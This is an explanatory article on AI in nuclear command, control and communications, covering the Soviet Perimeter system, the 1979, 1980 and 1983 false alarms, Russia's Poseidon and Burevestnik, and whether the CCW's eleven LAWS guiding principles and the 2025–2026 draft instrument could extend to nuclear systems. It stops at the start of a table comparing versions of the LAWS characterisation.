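# Autonomous Nuclear Weapons and AI in Nuclear Command: Extending the LAWS Guiding Principles or Writing a Separate Treaty

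## Autonomous weapons, nuclear command and the law on each

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have discussed rules for them since 2014, and in 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Over the same period, nuclear-armed states have begun adding artificial intelligence to the systems that warn them of attack and support their leaders' decisions. Do the rules drafted for LAWS apply to nuclear systems, and if not, should they? Should AI in nuclear command have its own treaty?

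In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Cortino and Murphy (2026) find no legal framework that requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in control. They call the eleven LAWS guiding principles "a promising starting point". Whether they are right depends on what nuclear command consists of and how much of it a rule about weapons can cover.

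### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry the order. The United States publishes more about its system than other states do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Together they must meet what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement: a president's order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one. Automation could help an order get through a damaged network, but it could also remove a check that would have stopped a false order.

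The chain begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars that then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Simple rule-based programs have helped sort these signals since the Cold War. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, suggest that newer AI could separate routine activity from threats much faster. AI could also search satellite images for launch preparations.

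The next stage is assessment. In the United States, an alert requires detections from two independent sensor systems that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Officers in command centres then compare the alert with other sources. AI could merge all these feeds, tell warheads from decoys and filter out false alarms. But the two-sensor rule protects against a fault in one kind of sensor, and it would protect much less against a fault in software that merged both streams before anyone looked at them. Such software is also hard to train. Rautenbach (2022) points out in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that much of the training data has to come from simulation, because there are no records of a large nuclear attack. AI models have improved enormously since that article appeared, but the gap in the data remains.

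If the threat looks real, the leader needs advice. Existing decision-support software calculates trajectories, likely points of impact and the time left, and lets commanders test "what-if" scenarios. AI could also rank the possible responses, draft new ones and reorder the list of targets as intelligence comes in.

Very few people can decide to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone decides; in India a political council under the prime minister does. A machine could in principle make the decision too, by launching whenever its inputs met some condition. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states in favour of human control over this decision.

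An authenticated order then has to reach the crews. American systems can compose the message very quickly once a human has decided. Very-low-frequency transmitters send it to submerged submarines, because seawater blocks most other radio waves, and aircraft can relay it if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. AI could route the message through a jammed or broken network faster than any operator.

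Delivery is the last step in using a nuclear weapon. A ballistic missile already has no crew, but it follows a course to a target that people chose before launch. AI could let a slower vehicle navigate for hours or days, evade defences and perhaps change its target on the way.

Other states organize nuclear command differently and disclose less about it. In China, the term NC3 refers mainly to the software of command systems, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Even in the United States, the system's boundary is hard to identify because most NC3 components also serve conventional forces. Drafters of a treaty on "AI in nuclear command" would have to decide how to treat a satellite that watches for both nuclear and conventional missiles.

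### What a rule could regulate

AI can decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, inform the humans who decide, or pilot the vehicle that carries the warhead. These roles call for quite different rules, and debates about "nuclear AI" go wrong when people don't distinguish between them.

The public worries most about a machine deciding to use nuclear weapons. The nearest historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had destroyed the leadership, which Rautenbach cites as the classic case of high automation in nuclear forces. A rule against machine decisions could simply require a human to decide, but it is hard to define what counts as deciding.

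AI that informs human decisions is already in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. NORAD's data used to sit in separate systems. Pathfinder combines feeds from more than 300 sensors into one picture, which lets operators assess threats faster. Because Pathfinder doesn't fire weapons, a ban on machine decisions would not cover it, even though a mistake in that picture could matter a great deal to whoever has to act on it. A useful rule for such software would have to cover testing, human checks and what leaders must know about its limits.

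The risk also varies among decision-support uses. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), one presenter placed logistics and predictive maintenance at the low end of the risk range. The presenters worried more about outputs that were meant for rapid decisions and that no human could validate.

An autonomous nuclear weapon system is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead and navigates, or could select its target, without human intervention. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, is the usual example. Humans may well order its launch and choose its target, so a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear use would not necessarily rule it out. The trouble with such a vehicle is that its owner may lose contact with it, or fail to recall it, while it carries a live warhead. Su and colleagues argue that the heavy use of uncrewed aircraft and underwater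 vehicles in the war between Russia and Ukraine is a reason to ensure that such vehicles never carry nuclear weapons.

States have no commonly agreed definition of LAWS, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed LAWS since 2017, has worked with a provisional one. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target on its own. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to keep the group's characterization, which it called "workable and principled" (ICRC, 2026).

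This wording excludes Pathfinder because it does not engage targets. It probably also excludes a nuclear torpedo on its way to a port that an officer selected, but it would cover one that searched for its own target. It would also cover a network that detected an attack, chose targets and fired, if the whole network counts as a weapon. Another obstacle to applying the draft to nuclear forces is that its opening words, which the group left in square brackets, tie the description to the scope of the conventional weapons convention.

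Autonomy also does not require AI. UNODA gives the example of land mines, which act by themselves once armed. A treaty that banned only "AI" from nuclear launch could therefore fail to cover an automatic trigger that followed a few fixed rules.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control by a person's place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can stop it. With humans out of the loop, the system acts without authorisation and nobody can stop it. For a nuclear launch, "on the loop" would mean that the launch went ahead unless an officer cancelled it in time.

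"In the loop" means different things for conventional and nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association traces the phrase to a 2012 American definition, which concerned operators who select and authorise particular targets. In nuclear policy, it covers a president's choice to start or end nuclear war. American officials now avoid the phrase for conventional weapons, saying it suggests that someone steers the weapon from launch to impact. Su and colleagues found that states have not made clear what they mean by it, or which actions leading to a nuclear decision must be left to humans.

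A person can formally be in the loop and still have almost no choice. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes. Part of that time goes to detecting the missile by satellite and radar, assessing the warning, gathering the president's advisers and getting the order to the crews. The president has only the remaining minutes to decide whether to launch the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads land, an option the United States keeps because those missiles might not survive the attack.

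In those minutes, the president might see a map with two hundred incoming warheads, a note that the software has high confidence in the track, and three responses, one marked as recommended. The president can refuse, but has no other way to see whether warheads are coming, cannot find out how the software arrived at its confidence, and does not see the responses it left off the list. If the software is right, refusing could mean losing the missiles, and perhaps the country.

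Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that the pace of AI can turn operators into "mere observers" and that people may trust its output too much or too little. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) is concerned that opaque AI advice can bias a decision-maker towards acting. Nobody knows how strong these effects would be in a real nuclear crisis.

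There is also a serious argument for using AI in nuclear command. Su and colleagues acknowledge that faster processing could leave leaders more time, and Rautenbach notes that software could assess intelligence without anger or fear. But the extra time helps only if leaders use it to think rather than act sooner. Rautenbach's own remedy is to give up launch on warning, or take the silo-based missiles off alert, so that the human in the loop has time to question what the screen shows.

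### The convention, the laws of war and the force of a promise

The talks on LAWS take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention is mostly a framework for five protocols, which contain the substantive rules on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. To join the convention, a state must accept at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. A binding rule on LAWS could be added as a sixth protocol.

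The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any party objects. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties (North Korea is not), and each of them can block a protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that under this rule, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations in November 2026. The parties instead gave the GGE two years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. A nuclear protocol would face the same obstacle, and the word "conventional" in the convention's title would be another.

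International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on the conduct of war, already governs attacks with any weapon, without a new protocol. Under the rule of distinction, forces may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The duty of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. According to ThePrint's report on the Geneva talks, one reason some states want more than this is that IHL places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines.

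The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that international humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons. That law applies directly to the choice of targets but has far less bearing on early warning, where the danger is a war that begins by mistake.

The legal force of a new rule would depend on its form. A treaty creates legal obligations, but only for the states that join. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons altogether, but it binds no nuclear-armed state because none has joined. A General Assembly resolution is much easier to get because it passes by vote and no state has a veto, but on disarmament it amounts to a recommendation. For example, a 2025 text on autonomous weapons, welcomed by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), only "calls upon" the CCW's parties to work towards completing their draft.

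A political declaration is a public commitment that creates no legal duty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made one in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two leaders can make such a declaration in one meeting, and their successors can drop it without breaking any law.

Nine states have nuclear weapons or are believed to have them: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan (Prus, 2026, *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*). The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises the first five as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. It limits the spread of nuclear weapons but does not regulate how those five command theirs. The other four are outside the treaty, and Israel has never confirmed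 that it has an arsenal. A rule negotiated only by the NPT's parties would therefore leave out four of the nine, and a CCW protocol would not cover North Korea even if the other eight accepted it.

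## Automatic and uncrewed nuclear systems from the Cold War to Poseidon

The Soviet Union probably came closer than any other state to letting a machine order a nuclear strike. Perimeter, its system for retaliating after the loss of its leaders, is better known as "Dead Hand". Specialists still disagree about whether anyone had to decide to launch once the system was on.

### Perimeter

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, it rejected launching on warning because American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, and because Soviet radars would have detected them too late to leave time for a decision. However, retaliating after an attack required someone to survive to give the order.

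In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the General Staff's duty officer would set up a call between the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use their "nuclear suitcases" to send a preliminary command. This command opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. It also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch, but only after confirming that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

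Perimeter would then send the launch order using command missiles, which had radio transmitters in place of warheads. As they flew, they would transmit the order directly to the silos, bypassing every commander in between.

People therefore decided whether to activate the system, but accounts differ on what happened at the reserve post. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described a nearly automatic machine in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). He wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and equipment did the rest. In his account, sensors registered nearby explosions and the loss of contact with the General Staff, and the equipment then composed the order, including unlock codes.

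Blair relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. He also described an exercise on 13 November 1984, in which a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command missile. The command missile relayed the order in flight to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then took off. The exercise is good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence about whether the crew at the radio station could have refused. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought Blair's theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

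Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, concluded instead that the Soviet Union never built a fully automated retaliatory system. He published a passage from a 1985 Soviet document in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and notified the adversary. It would be odd for Belyakov to ask for such a system in 1985 if Perimeter, tested the year before, was already fully automated.

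Podvig accepts that missiles could leave their silos without any action by local crews, and that outsiders don't know how much freedom the reserve post's operators had. But he finds that the system never ran in automatic mode, so someone still had to assess the situation. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyists' wiki HFUnderground, is a weak source, but it also leaves the last decision to a person. In its version, the machine waits and then passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

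Russia still keeps missiles for this purpose. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that a regiment at Yurya operates the Sirena-M missile, which they believe is a backup transmitter of launch codes. It carries no nuclear warhead, so a treaty that covered only nuclear-armed missiles would not apply to it.

The United States dealt with the same fear by giving launch authority to more people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This "pre-delegation" keeps a human in the loop, but that human may be a military commander rather than the president.

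### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display had all the signs of a strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It looked real because it came from test data, which the congressional audit office, GAO, said had entered the live warning system by mistake.

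Kimball (2019) writes that a false alarm put American bombers and missiles on full alert and that an emergency command aircraft took off. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, reports that the alarm woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to call President Carter when he learned it was false. Kimball dates Brzezinski's call to June 1980 instead.

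The alarms of 1980 looked far less convincing. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to test the lines, with the number of incoming missiles normally set to zero. A faulty chip began inserting the digit 2. In the early hours of 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200, and a few minutes after that it showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed different numbers.

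The numbers made little sense, and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD judged the information false, but bomber crews started their engines, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific, and the alert lasted about half an hour. NORAD then put its computers back in the earlier configuration to reproduce the fault. It returned on 6 June, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

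Officials disagreed about how dangerous this had been. In a memo quoted by Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer information. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It traced the false warnings to a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures. Fixing these problems cost more than $16 million.

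Requiring both radar and satellite detections would not have prevented the 1980 alarms. As RAND points out, such a rule filters out errors that affect only one kind of sensor, and the 1980 fault was in neither. Officers could recognise the fault because they could still check the sensors separately from the faulty display. Software that merges the sensor feeds could remove that safeguard unless operators keep access to the original data.

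On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite picked up what its software classified as a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes the software reported several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, and his crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported a false alarm. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

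Petrov had other reasons for doubt. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year, and he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and prone to errors. None of this was in the data the software had processed.

Petrov made a good decision, but he was not the only barrier between a software error and a launch. Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, other officers would probably have recognised the error, and Soviet procedure called for confirmation of an attack, normally by nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. At worst, Podvig argues, the leaders would have sent the preliminary command.

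### What the alarms say about human judgement

These cases show that people can use knowledge that a warning system lacks. A less famous Soviet incident from the mid-1970s shows this on a larger scale. A malfunction sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert, but only one division obeyed. According to Podvig, the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

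The June 1980 false alerts are less reassuring, because they suggest that a human in the loop who follows a checklist may add very little judgement. Strategic Air Command's officers followed a procedure to protect the bombers first, and did so again three days later, when they had good reason to distrust the screen. This was perhaps a sensible precaution, since getting crews into aircraft was reversible. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, had already complained of "complacency" about false alerts, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

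It is also hard to say how much credit human judgement deserves. Every warning in this record was false, so an officer who dismissed all of them would have been right every time. Nobody knows how the same people would have treated a real attack, and nobody ran an automatic launch system alongside them for comparison. The Soviet record is incomplete, and much of it comes from memoirs and interviews.

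Operators were sceptical partly because their equipment was unreliable. Podvig lists the low reliability of Soviet warning systems among the factors that reduced the danger. Better software would produce fewer false alarms, but officers who had seen it work well for years might be slower to doubt it when it failed.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build an automatic system of its own. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time available to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. It warned that a president might eventually have no time to act before an attack destroyed the command system. Lowther and McGiffin suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and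 direct the forces according to responses chosen in advance.

On this view, a president would still exercise control by setting the rules in advance. But the rules would have to anticipate the crisis. Petrov's judgement depended on the details of a particular night, and a president writing rules years ahead would not have such details.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) also concluded that states should avoid automated retaliatory launch. It warned that AI can fail badly in situations missing from its training data, and that an enemy could feed it false inputs.

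The argument from time is also weaker than it appears. Very short warning makes it harder to launch silo-based missiles before they are hit, but submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin could raise the serious objection that submarines are useless if nobody is left to order them to fire. Pre-delegation addresses this without an automatic launch, but it requires trusting more officers with the decision.

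A system that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, is much less vulnerable to false warnings than one that acts on a warning of attack. An automatic system taking its data from NORAD's computers in November 1979 would have received a convincing picture of an all-out attack. Lowther and McGiffin's emphasis on speed favors the more dangerous design, which acts on warning.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

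Russia's Poseidon torpedo automates a different part of nuclear war, the delivery of the warhead. It has intercontinental range and a warhead rumoured to yield several megatons. A submarine releases it at sea, and its reactor then drives it towards the target. President Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as one of several weapons that could get past American missile defences. In *For Putin, Increasing Russia's Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad's Modernization*, Starchak (2026) argues that Putin's main aim in upgrading the nuclear forces was to gain an advantage over the West, including by increasing the nuclear threat.

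Russia has published little about the torpedo's software. Poseidon must be able to navigate underwater for long periods without instructions, but it could do so without being able to choose a target. The simplest design would follow a stored route to a port selected before launch, and no public evidence shows that Poseidon does more. Whether the LAWS guiding principles apply to it depends partly on what its software can do.

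Underwater trials of Poseidon began in December 2018. Kristensen and colleagues list an apparent aborted test in November 2022, the release of a mock-up in January 2023 and another test in October 2025. As of March 2026, they did not believe the weapon was operational. The submarine Belgorod, delivered in 2022, can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes. A second carrier, the Khabarovsk, was launched in November 2025, about four years after its original delivery date. Russia has scheduled delivery of Poseidon for 2027.

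Burevestnik is a ground-launched cruise missile that also combines a nuclear engine with a nuclear warhead. The engine is meant to let it fly for many hours and approach from unexpected directions. Cruise missiles have followed stored routes for decades, and no public evidence suggests that Burevestnik selects its own targets. Because it flies through air, operators could in principle contact it by radio, but Russia has not said whether they can redirect or recall it.

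The missile has a poor test record. Kristensen and colleagues count nearly a dozen failures. After one of them, an attempt to recover the missile from the sea killed five scientists and two soldiers. Putin claimed a successful test in October 2023. Two years later Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, reported a flight of about 14,000 kilometres lasting some fifteen hours. A probable launch site near Vologda was still under construction in March 2026, with four of nine suspected launcher garages complete.

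After the 2025 tests, President Trump announced on 30 October that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with Russia. According to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, he seems to have mistaken tests of nuclear propulsion for nuclear explosions. The Kremlin quickly explained that the tests had not involved a nuclear explosion.

Hruby and Miller favour a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood and proven. In 2021 they doubted that such systems could reliably identify objects, plan routes without GPS or resist cyberattacks. Some of these technical objections may weaken as AI improves, but a torpedo in deep water will still be difficult to call back.

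### Must a nuclear bomber or submarine have a crew?

A crew can receive a recall order, report a fault or refuse to continue, and American commanders have said they value this. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile forces, told Congress that he wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. But the Air Force has described the B-21 as designed to operate with or without a crew. Rand was expressing a preference about how to use the aircraft, and a later commander could disagree.

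Russia's pursuit of Poseidon shows it accepts at least one uncrewed nuclear vehicle that travels a long way to its target. Russia's next class of missile submarine, the Arktur, may also carry an uncrewed underwater vehicle, though Kristensen and colleagues say the design is still unclear.

No treaty requires a crew on any of these platforms. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, capped long-range ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, and Poseidon is neither. The treaty expired in February 2026.

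## The eleven guiding principles of 2019 and the negotiations that followed

States have never agreed on rules for vehicles like Poseidon. The closest text is the eleven guiding principles for LAWS, which the CCW's parties have been trying to turn into firmer commitments since 2019.

### How ten principles became eleven

In November 2013 the CCW's parties decided to hold an informal meeting of experts on LAWS, which took place in Geneva in May 2014. They held two more in 2015 and 2016. Delegates had no power to negotiate at these meetings and spent much of the time discussing what counts as an autonomous weapon. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference created the GGE, which first met in November 2017. The name "group of experts" is slightly misleading, because any party can take part and most participants are diplomats.

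By 2018 governments disagreed about what the group should produce. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over weapons. France and Germany had suggested a political declaration. The United States and Russia saw no need for new law. Under the consensus rule, the group's report could include only what no government objected to. The 2018 report listed ten "possible guiding principles". The group added one more in 2019, now principle (c), on how humans and machines interact. At their annual meeting that November, the parties adopted all eleven as an annex to the meeting's report.

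A short preamble affirms that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's further work. It adds that the principles are "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In paraphrase, they are:

- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including any LAWS that states may develop or use.
- (b) Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems, because accountability cannot pass to machines. States should consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle.
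- (c) Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. It may take various forms and occur at various stages of the weapon's life. How much of it a weapon needs, and of what quality, depends on factors such as the operational context and what the weapon can do.
- (d) When states develop, deploy or use an emerging weapons system "in the framework of the CCW", they must make sure that someone is accountable for it under international law. One means of doing so is to keep the system under a responsible human chain of command.
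- (e) States that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- (f) States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that the weapons will spread or that terrorists will get them.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying emerging technologies in any weapons system.
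- (h) States should consider using these technologies to uphold compliance with IHL and other legal obligations.
- (i) States should not anthropomorphize these technologies when they draft policy.
- (j) Discussions and measures under the CCW should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of "intelligent autonomous technologies", or access to them.
- (k) The CCW, which seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations, offers an appropriate framework for the issue.

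Only three of the eleven principles, (b), (d) and (e), use the word "must", and two of those refer explicitly to law that already binds states. No principle bans a weapon. Principle (b) requires human responsibility but not human control, and an officer can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can influence once it has left the ship.

Principle (c) comes closest to dealing with control, but it can be interpreted very broadly. If human-machine interaction can happen at any stage of a weapon's life, a government could argue that careful programming and testing, years before an attack, are enough. *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), a policy note by Richard Moyes for the British non-profit Article 36, reads the phrase "operational context" as a partial safeguard because it implies that some of the interaction should happen when people can take the circumstances into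 account. But Moyes concedes that a state could interpret the context as broadly as "the system will be used at sea". He calls the principle useful, though only as a placeholder for more substantial work.

The compromise is clearer in the later principles. According to the advocacy group Article 36, the United States was the main force behind (h), which reflects its argument that new weapons technology can reduce the risk to civilians. Principle (j) addresses some delegations' fear that a weapons rule would hold back civilian technology. Treaty supporters got a preamble that kept their proposal alive. Principle (k) calls the CCW an appropriate framework, which leaves open the use of other forums.

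### A guide for talks, presented as a declaration

The principles create no legal obligations. Some, such as (a) and (e), restate law that already binds states, but a state that ignored (f) or (g) would break no rule.

Article 36 objects more specifically to how France and Germany used the principles. The preamble presents them as guidance for the group's own work, and both (i) and (j) refer to "potential policy measures" that the group had yet to write. France and Germany nevertheless republished them with the same wording as a political declaration, "11 Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic network they led. Moyes argues that the new label let the two governments say they had delivered the political declaration they had promised to work for.

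He also criticises the principles' content. Principle (a) confirms that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which no state had denied. The principles omit human rights law, which matters when police use such weapons outside a war. His best point is that a military could authorise a system with so much freedom of action that its commander stays formally accountable for results that he or she could not reasonably be responsible for. Principle (d), which relies on the chain of command, does not address this problem.

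Moyes is right that a guide for diplomats does not commit any defence ministry to change a weapon, although Article 36 favours stronger regulation and was always likely to criticise a consensus text. So when Cortino and Murphy call the principles a promising starting point for nuclear command, they can only mean a starting point for negotiation, because negotiators would still have to write the rules.

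The principles did at least serve the purpose stated in the preamble. Later drafts repeat, almost word for word, the statement that accountability cannot pass to machines and the references to a weapon's entire life cycle, a responsible chain of human command and the legal review of new weapons.

### From principles to a draft instrument

The next attempt to get a negotiating mandate failed at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The group's reports nevertheless became more concrete, with more practical guidance than principle (c) had offered. *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a page from the Geneva internet-policy observatory Digital Watch, summarises the group's 2023 report, which concluded that states should limit the types of targets these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

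In November 2023 the parties instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). An "instrument" could be a treaty or a declaration, so both camps could keep working on the same document. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

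Supporters of a treaty also used the UN General Assembly. In December 2023, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. In resolution 80/57 of 2025, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". It adopted a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command at the same session.

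Large majorities in New York did not change the consensus rule in Geneva, but support for a treaty was growing there too. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. These states were ready to negotiate from the text but had not necessarily accepted it as written.

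### What the draft of December 2025 would require

The 18 December 2025 version records what the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Under this version, a LAWS must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" by itself.

"Identify" was a late and contested addition. The chair's text at the September 2025 session had mentioned only selecting and engaging targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists the choice of functions among the most debated issues of that week. The extra verb narrows the category because a system must now identify, select and engage targets to qualify, so a weapon that chose among targets a person had already identified could fall outside it.

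Other clauses widen the characterisation again, so that a system still counts even if a human set its target parameters, or if it can be used only to damage objects or injure people. The last clause leaves the whole characterisation open to change, including "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

The characterisation opens with the phrase "Within the scope of the application of the CCW" in square brackets, which usually mean that states have not agreed on the wording. The convention's article on scope refers to situations of armed conflict and does not mention kinds of weapon. On a strict reading, the phrase would therefore keep policing out of the draft but would not by itself exclude nuclear arms. A government that wanted them excluded could cite the convention's title, which refers to conventional weapons, or ask for an exclusion under the clause that allows one. Neither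 this draft nor the eleven principles mention nuclear weapons.

The draft's standard for human involvement, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines two vocabularies. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the ICRC and many treaty supporters want "meaningful human control".

If a commander sends out a drone to find and attack enemy radars, the drone is a LAWS under the draft, even though the commander chose the type of target. A human should assess the legal obligations that apply, and the people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the drone's effects. To do this, they should limit the area it searches, the time it flies and the number of attacks it can make on its own. The drone should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, for example by learning in flight to treat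 trucks as targets. Someone should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

The draft does not require a human to approve each attack, so it would allow a weapon with no human in the loop. Nuclear-armed states have said that a human should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a much stricter standard.

The draft uses "should" for most of these measures. Its firm prohibitions, which mainly repeat existing law, bar states from using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. One of the "should" measures could be more demanding, because it would restrict the targets of LAWS to "military objects", which, taken literally, would rule out attacks aimed at soldiers.

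The rest covers the people and procedures around the weapon. States should test it in realistic simulations, train operators to understand its limits, provide clear interfaces, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also have ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The draft applies these measures only to weapons that engage targets, though much of this would also be sensible for decision-support software.

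Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes complaints from some participants in the talks that the December version had dropped previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The chair, who wanted a finished text for the review conference in November 2026, urged delegations not to bring new ideas.

### The report of September 2026

The group held its last two sessions under this mandate in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The characterisation kept changing until the end. A working paper on target selection (Sari, 2026) quotes an intermediate version by the chair. The final wording is in paragraph 25 of the group's report, which Aurel Sari analyses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). All four versions below also require that the system can act without intervention by a human operator.

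| Version | What makes up the system | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
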